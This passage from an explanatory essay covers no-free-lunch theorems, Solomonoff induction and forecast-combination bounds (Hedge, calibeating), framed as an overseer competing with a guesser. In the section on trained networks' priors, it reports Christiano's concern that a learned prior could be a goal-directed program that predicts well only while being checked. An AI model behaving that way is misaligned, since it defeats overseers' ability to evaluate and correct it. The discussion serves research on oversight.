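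Wolpert knew of such exceptions and wrote a separate article about them, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). An earlier working paper of his states that, for squared error, some learners do better than others on average, with no assumption about the target. But each learner still does only as well as a "randomized" version of itself. In the factory example, a guesser averages 1.20 nats whether it studies the records or tosses a coin to decide which label gets its 0.9.

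So in this exception, caution improves an overseer's score but learning does not. Consider an overseer that follows Laplace's rule, which gives the next trial a success probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* successes in *n* trials. After two factories out of two have stayed open, it gives the next one a 0.75 chance of staying open, and its average loss over all targets is 0.84 nats. It beats the guesser but loses to an overseer that ignores the records and always answers 0.5. Even that hedging overseer doesn't win in every possible world. If both riverside kinds shut and the guesser had given each closure a probability of 0.9, the guesser's loss is 0.11 nats per input and the hedger's is 0.69.

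### Sequences that never end

Wolpert's averages depend on equal weighting, but Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proved results that need no weighting. They concern a learner that predicts each digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it. The learner succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Every method has what Belot calls an evil twin, which predicts 1 when the method predicts 0 and vice versa. If the method gets every prediction right from some point on, its twin gets every prediction wrong from then on, so the two never succeed on the same sequence. Therefore no method succeeds on every sequence where at least one method succeeds.

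One method can still be better than another. Suppose each digit stands for a year at a factory, with 1 meaning that the factory stays open. An overseer that always predicts 1 succeeds on every history in which the shutdowns eventually stop. It can also handle a factory that shuts every eleventh year if it keeps a second rule that predicts this pattern and switches rules whenever it makes a mistake. At such a factory, it makes one mistake, in year 11, and follows the right rule from then on. It still succeeds on all the histories it could handle before. Belot uses the same method of switching rules to add any list of sequences, even an infinite one, to those a method can learn.

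The improved method makes extra mistakes on some histories. If the factory shuts in year 11 and never again, the improved method wrongly predicts another shutdown in year 22, while the old method does not. Wolpert's average counts every such mistake, but Belot's standard ignores any finite number of them. Belot can therefore rank some learners above others, and, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, his results go against the claim that all learners are equivalent.

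But the improvements never lead to a best method. Belot quotes a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any learning machine, one can construct a regularity that the machine cannot pick up, for instance by making each digit the opposite of what the machine predicts. If the machine runs a computer program, another program can produce this sequence, so someone could build a second machine that predicts it perfectly, but that machine will have a weakness of the same kind.

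Success is also very rare among all possible sequences. After a method makes its last mistake, the sequence matches the method's predictions, so the digits up to that point determine the rest. One can list every finite string of digits, and therefore every sequence on which a given method succeeds, but there are uncountably many infinite sequences, too many to list. Belot also considers a looser standard that allows endless mistakes as long as they become a vanishing fraction of all predictions. Each method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these still form a meagre set, which topologists usually treat as negligible.

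An overseer that forecasts probabilities is no better off. Here Belot supposes that chance produces each digit according to fixed probabilities, which may depend on the earlier digits, and the forecaster's task is to get ever closer to those probabilities. The evil twin now gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever digit the forecaster thinks less likely, or to the digit 0 if the forecaster thinks them equally likely. Their forecasts for any digit are then at least 0.4 apart, so at least one of them is always 0.2 or more away from the true probability, and no process exists that both can learn. The twin is a bold and perverse guesser, yet if the digits follow its probabilities, its forecasts are exactly right every time and the original forecaster's are always off by at least 0.4.

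For Belot, choosing a way of learning amounts to "a bet about what the world is like". But the setting deliberately assumes little about how the digits are produced. Belot notes that a learner who knows that every digit comes from tossing the same biased coin can easily estimate the bias from the data. The rarity results also depend on a choice of topology, which is standard for sequences of digits but more open to question for probabilistic processes. The results about evil twins do not depend on that choice.

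### A world with nothing to learn

Critics of Wolpert's theorem have mostly attacked the equal weighting. If all sixteen ways to label the four kinds of factory are equally likely, each label is in effect a separate coin toss, so evidence about factories away from the river has no bearing on the others, and all learners do equally well. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, observe that on this assumption a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and co-authors, who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

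Wolpert replies that he never recommended the uniform weighting and uses it only to compare learners. He argues that a learner's defenders must show not only that the real world departs from uniformity, but that it does so in a way that favors their learner. This is because one can average over weightings as well as over targets, and a learner that does better than another under some weightings does correspondingly worse under the rest.

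Schurz, in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that averaging over all targets is essentially the same as assuming a uniform prior, so the assumption is central. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that averaging over weightings raises the same problem one level up, because it treats all the weightings alike. They argue that the burden of proof is on Wolpert and that he has not justified his claim that all learners are equivalent.

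They are right about that claim, but they also defend a weaker one that doesn't require averaging. For most standard learning problems, any learner that goes straight from data to predictions will do badly in some situation where another learner does well. This is enough to show that a lucky guesser can outperform a better-calibrated overseer in some situations.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods are not learners of this kind. Besides data, these methods need a model, which is a set of hypotheses chosen for the problem. We can then reasonably ask a method to do as well as possible relative to whatever model it is given. Cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation by that standard. An overseer could claim the same kind of advantage relative to its own model of how factories behave, but a guesser with a different model might still beat it.

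### Betting on simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter propose replacing the uniform weighting with the Solomonoff prior, which favours simple targets by giving more weight to patterns that short computer programs can produce. They prove that under this weighting some learner has an average error below one half, if there are enough inputs and only a fixed number of them are unseen.

The proof relies on one simple case. Suppose all the labels seen so far are 1. A very short program can label everything 1, so that target keeps a certain minimum weight however many inputs there are. A target with a 0 hidden among the unseen inputs needs a program that specifies where the exception is, and its weight shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Predicting 1 for the unseen inputs therefore does better than chance. For every other pattern of training labels, a learner can at least match chance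 by always predicting whichever label, 0 or 1, has the lower average error, so its overall average error is below one half.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it does not show that the advantage is large. Also, some non-uniform weightings give no learner an advantage. Suppose that factories away from the river are certain to stay open, and that each riverside kind has an independent 50% chance of staying open. That weighting is far from uniform over the sixteen targets, but the records of factories away from the river still don't help predict what happens to the riverside ones.

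Even when the truth is simple, a preference for simplicity can fail badly if the training data are unrepresentative. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of sixteen inputs, the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first digit. If a learner trains on the first eight, every label it sees is 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining inputs. A guesser that predicted 1 for all of them, for no good reason, would get a perfect score. If coin tosses had decided which inputs to train on, the learner would very probably have found the right rule. An overseer whose records cover only factories away from the river has the same problem as the learner that saw only the first eight numbers.

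Wolpert replies that attempts to refute his theorem with this kind of mathematics assume a particular prior. That is true, and Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge it. They defend the assumption with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations, and say that targets with no structure are no more interesting to predict than coin tosses.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that the real world favours simple targets. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data almost never have a short program, and the chance that a random string of binary digits can be shortened by ten or more digits is at most 1 in 512. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including two well-known image collections,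 and most of the labels took up far less space than random ones would. They could therefore reject the hypothesis that the image labels were uniformly random with extremely high confidence.

They also found a preference for simplicity in the learners:

- They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, and trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks predicted the labels well, although the images had no spatial structure for them to use.
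- They wrote small arithmetic formulas that generate number sequences, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured how probable GPT-3, a language model from 2020, found each one. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex. Larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly.
- They generated sequences with versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, that had random settings and no training at all. Even these produced simple sequences far more often than chance would.

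If real problems and neural networks both tend toward simplicity, one general learner can do well on many kinds of problem. Goldblum and colleagues also calculate that a developer could test 100 million models on 20,000 examples, pick the best, and be more than 99% sure that its error rate on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. This is much more reassuring than Aldous's tournament of 300 forecasters and 100 questions, mainly because the developer has far more examples. But the calculation assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the test examples.

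This evidence is a strong reason not to treat the uniform average as a description of the problems people work on. It is less useful to an overseer against a particular guesser, because both may be making simple assumptions. The rules "factories stay open" and "factories shut if they are beside a river" are both simple, and both fit the overseer's records. The evidence also comes from problems people have already met, so using it to predict new ones means assuming that the future will resemble the past. The philosopher David Hume raised this difficulty in the eighteenth century, and Goldblum and colleagues begin their paper with it.

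### What an overseer can claim

No overseer can beat every guesser in every possible world, so calling an overseer better requires stating how much weight each world gets. Ruling out some worlds is also a weighting, because it gives them zero weight.

In the factory example, let *p* be the weight given to the world in which both riverside kinds stay open, and *q* the weight given to the world in which both shut. In each of the two mixed worlds, the overseer and the guesser both make one error, so these worlds don't affect the comparison. The guesser's expected number of errors minus the overseer's is 2(*p* − *q*), so the overseer is the better forecaster exactly when *p* is larger than *q*.

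If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.1, the overseer expects to make 0.4 errors and expects the guesser to make 1.6. A guesser that swaps the two weights gets the opposite result from the same formula and records. More records of factories away from the river can settle the dispute only if both sides already accept some connection between those factories and the ones beside the river.

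## How much depends on the prior an overseer starts with?

An overseer could try to avoid the dispute over riverside factories by giving some weight to every pattern a computer program could produce, then adjusting those weights to fit the records. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of this kind in 1964, and some of its supporters believe that it solves the problem of induction. The method guarantees that the overseer's total loss never exceeds that of a given computable rival by more than a fixed amount. But that amount depends on the overseer's starting weights and can be very large.

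### Solomonoff induction

The method needs the observations as a string of binary digits. For a single factory, these could be a 1 for each year it stayed open and a 0 for each year it shut. The overseer then proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses a reference machine. This is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any other computer's programs once it has a suitable translator. The machine reads a program as a string of bits and prints digits.
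2. It gives every program of *L* bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.
3. It discards every program whose output conflicts with the digits seen so far.
4. It works out what share of the remaining weight belongs to programs that print a 1 next. That share is its probability that the next digit is a 1.

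Suppose a factory has stayed open for ten years, and only three programs fit. "Always open" takes 5 bits, "shuts every eleventh year" takes 9, and "open for ten years, then shut for good" takes 10. Their weights are 32/1024, 2/1024 and 1/1024, so the overseer gives a shutdown in year 11 a probability of 3/35, or about 9%. If the factory does shut, "always open" drops out, and the eleven-year cycle has two thirds of the remaining weight. (The lengths are invented, and a real machine would have infinitely many programs that fit.)

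Hypotheses can also state probabilities instead of fixed digits. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that weighted mixtures of probabilistic hypotheses define the same family of forecasters. The overseer can therefore learn that a factory has a steady 2% chance of shutting down each year.

### What a small weight costs

Suppose the overseer gives a hypothesis *h* the weight *w*. The probability it assigns to any sequence of results is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses, and *h* alone contributes *w* times the probability that *h* assigns. Therefore:

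overseer's probability for the results ≥ *w* × *h*'s probability for the results

A forecaster's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence, because the probabilities of successive results multiply and so their logarithms add. Taking minus the natural logarithm of both sides gives the mixture bound:

overseer's total loss ≤ *h*'s total loss + ln(1/*w*)

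The bound holds for every sequence, whether or not *h* is true. Suppose the overseer gives 99% of its weight to a 2% chance of a shutdown at each supplier, and 1% to the guesser's figure of 90%. The overseer can never fall more than ln(100), or 4.61 nats, behind the guesser. If three suppliers in a row shut down, the guesser leads by 3.44 nats after the first shutdown, 4.56 after the second and 4.60 after the third, when nearly all the overseer's weight is on the guesser's figure.

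In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis whose shortest program has *K* bits gets a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ. The overseer's total log loss can therefore exceed that of the hypothesis by at most *K* bits (using base-2 logarithms), which equals *K* ln 2, or about 0.69*K*, nats.

If the hypothesis is a fixed pattern and it is true, its loss is zero, so the overseer loses at most *K* bits however long the sequence continues. Each time the overseer favours the wrong digit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to its loss. It can therefore make at most *K* such mistakes, or 100 for a pattern that takes 100 bits to write.

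This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because most sequences have no program much shorter than themselves. For these sequences, *K* is about as large as the number of digits, so the bound allows a mistake on every digit.

### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives an example in Python. A two-line program prints 0 forever, while a program that prints ten 0s and then 1s also needs a counter. After ten 0s, an overseer that measures length in Python would expect another 0. But in a language with a built-in command for ten 0s followed by 1s, the second program could be shorter, and the overseer would expect a 1.

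Supporters of the method reply with the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs after reading a translator. If the translator is *c* bits long, the shortest program for any pattern is at most *c* bits longer on the first machine than on the second, and *c* is the same for every pattern.

The theorem doesn't limit the size of *c*. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two machines and then study an ever longer sequence, the difference in program length per digit approaches zero. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose two machines, the difference between them "can be literally anything". An overseer with fifty years of records from one factory is closer to the second situation.

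### A lead of 990 bits

Suppose a true rule about floods determines exactly when each factory shuts, and the rule takes 1,000 bits to write on the overseer's machine and 10 on the guesser's. The overseer can then lose at most 1,000 bits in total, while the guesser loses about 10 learning the rule. The guesser can therefore lead by up to about 990 bits, or 686 nats, before the overseer's forecasts must become about as good as the guesser's. The lead then stops growing, but the overseer does not win back what it has lost.

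Such a gap is possible only if the two machines are very different. A translator for the guesser's programs must be at least 990 bits long, because a shorter one would let the overseer write the rule in fewer than 1,000 bits. In effect, the guesser's machine has at least 990 bits of information built in that the overseer's lacks.

The bound limits the size of the lead but not how long it takes to build up. If the guesser's forecasts are already perfect, the time depends on how badly the overseer does:

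| Overseer's probability for what happens | Bits lost per forecast | Forecasts needed to lose 990 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | about 150 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 990 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | about 6,500 |

With one forecast a month, an overseer that always says 0.5 would take more than 82 years to lose 990 bits.

The lead is at most 990 bits and may be far smaller. The bound considers only one of the overseer's hypotheses, and others may predict nearly as well. If the flood rule shuts a factory once in fifty years, an overseer that has learned to give a shutdown a 2% chance each year loses about 7 bits over that period. The overseer may also know things that shorten the rule's description. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, recommend putting prior knowledge in front of the data. If a hydrology textbook comes first, a program can refer back to it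 instead of spelling out how rivers flood.

The calculation also assumes that the guesser's rule is true. Another rule might take 10 bits to encode on the overseer's machine and 1,000 on the guesser's. If that rule were true, the overseer could lead by 990 bits.

### Forecasting and acting

A forecaster sees the result whatever it predicted, so the bound can guarantee that it catches up, but an agent that chooses actions may never see what it was wrong about. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts the effects of its actions with a Solomonoff mixture and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The paper shows that some choices of universal Turing machine make AIXI behave absurdly.

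A "dogmatic prior" can be built around any computable plan of action. It puts nearly all the weight on a world that seems normal while the agent follows the plan but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a normal world without this threat has about 1% of the weight. Departing from the plan then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, so the agent follows the plan as long as it expects more than that from following it. The two worlds look the same until the agent departs, so an agent that keeps to the plan never finds evidence against the threat. If the plan is to predict every third binary digit correctly and the others wrongly, the agent scores 1/3 on average forever, while guessing by coin toss would score 1/2.

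This machine needs a translator of only about 7 bits to run the normal machine's programs. A handicap of that size would add only a few bits to a pure forecaster's total loss, but the machine can keep AIXI on a bad plan forever.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first *m* steps. Every program begins with *m* bits that scramble the agent's actions. The agent averages over all the ways to scramble them, so its actions make no difference to what it expects, and every plan seems equally good. Similarly, in forecasting, if the shortest program for a sequence has more bits than there are digits to predict, Solomonoff's bound doesn't rule out a mistake on every digit.

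An overseer that approves or rejects proposals can be in AIXI's position. When it rejects the stockpile, it still learns about the flood. But if it rejects every proposal to try a new supplier because it expects disaster, it never learns how one would have performed. One remedy is to make the agent explore, but Leike and Hutter warn that a known way of doing this requires the agent to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

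### Is there a natural machine?

These results depend on strange machines, so one defence is to insist on an ordinary one. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest measuring the length of programs in assembly language, the basic instructions of a computer's processor, which they consider fairly unbiased. Someone could make a long, complicated string seem simple by inventing a language in which the single letter *j* stands for it, but translating the program into assembly would require writing the string out in full.

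This rules out crude cheating, since no ordinary programming language has a built-in command for riverside factories. But nobody has found a principled way to pick one machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to weight machines by how easily other machines can simulate them. The attempt required a set of weights that this procedure would leave unchanged, and no such set exists. One could instead require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then one has to choose the standard machine, which is the same problem.

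Some preference for short programs is unavoidable on any machine. Because the weights add up to at most 1, no more than 100 programs can have a weight of 1% or more, and no more than a million can have a weight of one in a million or more. Since there are infinitely many programs, nearly all the long ones must have tiny weights. But the overseer can still rank the first billion hypotheses in any order, and the rules it argues about with a guesser may well be among them.

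### Agreement in the long run

Another defence is that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. Each Solomonoff prior in effect includes every other, because its machine can run the other machine's programs. Neth explains that a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins therefore applies, so forecasts based on any two Solomonoff priors converge with probability 1 as both are updated on more of the same data.

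"With probability 1" allows exceptions, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these forecasters there are sequences on which they never come to agree. The theorem also doesn't set a time by which they will agree, so it is little help to an overseer that has to decide this winter whether to buy a stockpile.

### What a computable overseer must miss

No real overseer can use Solomonoff induction exactly, because no program can compute its forecasts. Some programs run for a very long time before printing their next digit, others never print it, and no general procedure can tell them apart. A real overseer therefore needs a computable method. Putnam's argument, which Belot used to show that no method is best, applies to all such methods.

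If a forecaster states probabilities, each digit of the defeating sequence is the one it gives the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. The forecaster never gives the right digit a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit on every digit. A guesser that runs the program for this sequence loses nothing, so its lead grows without limit.

The defeating sequence can be very simple. When Neth applies the construction to a forecaster that gives every digit a probability of one half, it produces an endless sequence of 0s.

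*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses the argument to show how large a predictor must be. The program for the sequence that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its answers, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails completely on some simple sequence, and a predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to *n* bits must be about *n* bits long or more. Legg's proof holds even if the predictor has unlimited computing time and data.

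Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. It stores the number of programs of up to *n* bits that print for ever. To predict the next digit, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side until that many of them have printed enough digits, then copies one that matches the data so far. For *n* = 1,000, the stored number is about 1,000 bits long. An overseer able to learn every 1,000-bit flood rule therefore needs about 1,000 bits of its own, and it can't acquire them just by watching factories.

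An overseer could instead approximate Solomonoff induction, for example by stopping every program after a fixed number of steps. Neth argues that this undermines the defence based on long-run agreement. By Putnam's argument, any computable approximation that obeys the laws of probability gives zero probability to some computable sequence. If two approximations rule out different sequences, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not guarantee that they will come to agree. A 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which Neth cites, implies that at least one of the two must then give some probability to more shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would mean deciding in advance that certain computable patterns never occur.

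Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method can be universal, and that any learning method a computer can carry out has a restrictive inductive bias. He also doubts that the ideal of Solomonoff induction gives much guidance, because any actual prediction method counts as an approximation to it under some choice of reference machine and time limit. An overseer and a guesser could therefore disagree about everything and both claim to approximate it.

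Sterkenburg also does not think that simplicity explains why the ideal works. The mixture bound depends only on how much weight a hypothesis has, so it would still hold if long programs had more weight than some short ones. He considers findings that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns, such as those of Goldblum and colleagues, interesting but only a starting point, because one still has to ask which kinds of data suit that bias. He advises thinking hard about what inductive bias a learning method has and what it ought to have.

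### The prior inside a trained network

Christiano discussed a version of this problem in two blog posts in 2020. Training a neural network on past records relies on a prior, even though nobody writes one down. That prior depends on details of the training procedure, such as which versions of the network the procedure finds most easily, and may be far from what a person would believe after studying the same records. The network may therefore need more data than it would with a better prior, and may generalise in ways its developers would not endorse.

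Christiano worried that the network's prior could put AI systems that try to serve people's interests at a disadvantage. These systems may have to answer the questions on which the prior does badly, while systems with simple goals may never have to.

A learner with a poor prior may also learn a better one. Christiano imagined a clumsy programming language in which every character has to be typed ten times, so a rule of 100 characters takes 1,000. But if a 30-character program can translate from a better language, the learner needs only 300 characters for the translator and 100 for the rule, or 400 in total. The shortest program that predicts the data then starts with the translator. Christiano feared that the learned prior might be a program with goals of its own that would predict well only while someone was checking, in which case the overseer would have trained a guesser without meaning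 to. He was unsure how serious these problems would be in practice.

His preferred solution was to give the system a better prior from the start, one good enough that no network trained under it could predictably do better. He proposed the following procedure for forecasting:

1. A person reads a few pages of background assumptions and says how probable they are.
2. The person forecasts individual questions on the supposition that the assumptions are true. A network learns to imitate these forecasts on both past and future questions.
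3. A search finds the assumptions with the best total score, which is the log of their prior probability plus the logs of the probabilities they give to the known answers.
4. The network uses the winning assumptions to forecast the future questions.

Suppose the person gives a 50% chance to a set of assumptions on which factories seldom shut, and 1% to another on which riverside factories shut in wet years. The second set becomes more probable than the first if its log loss on the past records is lower by more than ln(50), or 3.9 nats. The network has practised imitating the person on both past and future questions, so it does not have to extend a pattern from one to the other by itself.

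Christiano acknowledged that the search might be much harder than ordinary training, and that someone who has read a few pages won't forecast as well as someone who has spent years with the records. He hoped that AI systems could debate the implications of assumptions too long for any person to read. He later commented that the plan seemed really hard, because the assumptions might have to look a lot like the internal settings of a neural network.

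If a network outperforms its overseer because its prior suits the questions, its win differs from the lucky wins in Aldous's tournaments. Suppose a factory shuts every eleventh year. The overseer gives a shutdown a 2% chance every year, while the guesser gives it 90% in years 11, 22 and so on, and 1% in other years. The guesser gains 3.9 nats on the overseer in each cycle, so an overseer that never revises its forecasts will be 39 nats behind after 110 years. The guesser may have been lucky to start with the right cycle in mind, but the outcomes involve no chance because the factory's schedule is fixed.

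Now suppose the factory has an independent 2% chance of shutting each year, and the guesser still says 90% every eleventh year. If the factory happens to shut in year 11, the guesser gains 3.8 nats on the overseer. But each time the guesser says 90% and the factory stays open, it loses 2.3 nats, so two misses more than cancel the gain.

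## How far ahead can a guesser stay once the overseer learns from results?

An overseer that never revises its forecasts can fall behind a well-suited guesser without limit. But an overseer that sees each of the guesser's forecasts before making its own can cap the guesser's lead, even if it doesn't know where those forecasts come from.

### Adding the guesser to the mixture

The overseer treats the guesser as one more hypothesis in its mixture. Suppose it gives the guesser a weight of 1/1,000 and the rest to its own earlier forecasting method. Its new forecast is the weighted average of the two. After each result, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the guesser or the earlier method gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. By the mixture bound, the overseer's total log loss never exceeds the guesser's by more than ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats.

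The guesser with a built-in flood rule could gain up to 686 nats on an overseer that had to learn the rule from the records. The overseer here can copy the guesser's forecasts instead of learning the rule. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) point out in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that an adviser whose forecasts are used this way can be a black box with unknown computing power and private sources of information. The bound holds whether the guesser wins through knowledge or luck.

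Listening to a useless guesser adds almost nothing to the overseer's loss. The overseer's old forecasts have a weight of 999/1,000, so its total loss can exceed the loss from those forecasts alone by at most ln(1,000/999), or about 0.001 nats.

Suppose the overseer's old forecast is always a 2% chance of a shutdown and the guesser's is always 90%. Three suppliers in a row shut, and the next three stay open:

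| | Guesser's weight | Overseer's next forecast of a shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| After one shutdown | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| After two | 67% | 61% |
| After three | 99% | 89% |
| Then one stays open | 90% | 81% |
| Two stay open | 49% | 45% |
| Three stay open | 9% | 10% |

After the three shutdowns, the overseer is 4.5 nats ahead of where its old forecasts would have left it. It loses nearly all of that gain when the guesser's luck ends.

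Even with a ceiling of 6.9 nats, an overseer can miss out on a lot of money. The $60,000 stockpile is worth buying only if the chance of a shutdown is above 12%, so this overseer rejects it for the first two suppliers and forgoes $440,000 each time. It would have bought the first stockpile only if it had given the guesser a starting weight of more than 11%.

The method also works with many guessers. If the overseer gives equal weights to 300 forecasters, the number in Aldous's tournament, it never falls more than ln(300), or about 5.7 nats, behind the luckiest of them.

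### Hedge

Overseers often care about losses other than log loss, such as money. The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire devised, works for any loss that stays between fixed limits. With *N* forecasters and losses between 0 and 1, the overseer proceeds as follows:

1. It gives every forecaster the same weight.
2. It forecasts the weighted average of their forecasts.
3. When it sees the result, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by e^(−*η* × loss), where *η* is a learning rate that it has chosen in advance. It then returns to step 2.

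With log loss and *η* = 1, this is the same as the mixture, because e^(−log loss) is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a bound for losses that are convex, which means that averaging two forecasts never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. The proof follows the sum of the weights without rescaling them. The sum starts at *N* if each weight starts at 1. After *T* rounds it is at least the best forecaster's own weight, e^(−*ηL*), where *L* is that forecaster's total loss. In each round, the logarithm of the sum falls by at least *η* times the overseer's loss, minus *η*²/8. Putting these facts together gives:

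overseer's total loss ≤ *L* + (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8

A low learning rate raises the middle term because the overseer is slow to abandon a bad forecaster, while a high one raises the last term because the overseer overreacts to chance. The best compromise is *η* = √(8 ln *N*/*T*), which limits the overseer's regret to at most √((*T*/2) ln *N*).

With two forecasters and 1,000 rounds, *η* is 0.074 and the regret is at most 18.6. With 10,000 forecasters, the regret is at most 68, so the bound grows slowly with the number of forecasters.

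If the overseer can't average actions, it can pick a forecaster at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. The bound then applies to its expected loss. Suppose it decides on stockpiles for 1,000 suppliers, and no decision can cost more than $500,000. A regret of 18.6 is then $9.3 million, or $9,300 per decision. With a hundred times as many decisions, it would be $930 per decision.

An overseer that doesn't know how many rounds there will be can lower its learning rate as it goes. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that this roughly doubles the bound, to 37.5 for two forecasters and 1,000 rounds.

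The overseer can also start with unequal weights, as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) explains. But giving the guesser a low starting weight is a worse trade-off here than under log loss. If the guesser starts at 1/1,000, the best bound on its lead over 1,000 rounds is 59. At the learning rate that gives this bound, the overseer's regret against its own old forecasts could be as high as 29 by the same formula, because the term *ηT*/8 remains however low the guesser's weight is.

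Some regret is unavoidable. Suppose the loss is absolute error, one forecaster always says 1, the other always says 0, and coin tosses decide the results. Whatever the overseer says, its expected loss over 1,000 rounds is 500. But 1,000 tosses rarely split evenly, and the luckier forecaster loses only about 487.4 on average. The difference of about 12.6 is the overseer's expected regret, and all of it is due to luck. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) confirms that no algorithm can improve on the rate at which Hedge's regret grows in the worst case, though it calls the bound pessimistic in many easier cases.

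An overseer can do much better with some losses, such as squared error. For such losses, *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives a version of the bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. With squared error and *η* = ½, regret is at most 2 ln *N*, or about 1.4 with two forecasters.

Unlike Goldblum and colleagues' calculation about choosing among 100 million models, none of these bounds assumes that the future will resemble the past. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that guarantees relying on that assumption fail when an algorithm changes the environment it predicts, as when forecasts of congestion lead someone to reroute traffic. Hedge's bound still holds in such cases, because it applies to whatever results occur. But it compares the overseer and the guesser on the same results. If the overseer's choices influenced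 those results, following the guesser from the start might have led to different ones.

### Correcting the guesser's forecasts

Hedge lets an overseer do almost as well as the guesser, but an overseer can beat a guesser who exaggerates. In the rainy town, an overseer with a long record of the guesser's forecasts could treat a forecast of 0.95 as 0.8 and score 0.16, which is better than the guesser's 0.1825. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) show that an overseer can learn such corrections from results as they come in, with a guarantee that holds for any weather and any forecasts.

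Under Foster and Hart's rule, the overseer replaces each of the guesser's forecasts with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If the guesser has said 0.95 on ten earlier days and it rained on eight of them, the overseer says 0.8 the next time the guesser says 0.95. They call this "calibeating" because the overseer beats the guesser's score by the guesser's calibration error.

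The overseer has to use the average so far instead of the final average, but this adds little to its error. On the *i*th day with a given forecast, the extra squared error is at most 1/*i*, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows only logarithmically. After *t* days, if the guesser uses *B* different forecasts, the overseer's average squared error exceeds the ideal by at most *B*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*. With two forecasts and 1,000 days, this bound is 0.016. In the rainy town, the bound guarantees that the overseer is ahead of the guesser after about 670 days.

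Foster and Hart also give a slightly more complicated rule that divides the bound by four. The overseer adds half a day to its count of rainy days and one day to the total, so eight rainy days out of ten become 8.5/11, or 0.77. The overseer is then sure to be ahead after about 130 days. Foster and Hart prove that no rule can make the error shrink faster than (ln *t*)/*t*.

The overseer uses only the way the guesser sorts the days, so labels like "red day" and "blue day" would be just as useful as probabilities. If the guesser tosses a coin to choose between 0.95 and 0.05, it rains on about half the days in each group, and the overseer soon forecasts about 0.5 whatever the guesser says.

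Averaging past results doesn't work if the guesser rarely repeats a forecast. If the guesser forecasts 0.951 one day and 0.952 the next, the overseer has no earlier days with the same forecast to average. The overseer could round the forecasts to the nearest tenth, but would lose any information in the extra digits.

An overseer with its own information can group days by the combination of the guesser's forecast and its own. Foster and Hart extend this to any number of forecasters, but the number of groups grows quickly: ten forecasters who each use eleven different forecasts produce about 26 billion combinations. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, avoid this by correcting each forecaster separately and then combining the corrected forecasts with an algorithm like Hedge. Under squared error or log loss, the total extra loss then grows only with the logarithm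 of the number of forecasters.

Chen and colleagues also prove that calibeating is equivalent to keeping regret low. The overseer runs a separate learner for each forecast the guesser uses, and each learner is measured against the best fixed answer for the days when the guesser gives that forecast. For squared error and log loss, the total extra loss grows with the logarithm of *T*. For bounded proper scoring rules in general, the best possible guarantee grows with the square root of *T*, as Hedge's does. In *Calibeating for General Proper Losses*, Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta (2026) obtain logarithmic growth for a whole family of scoring rules.

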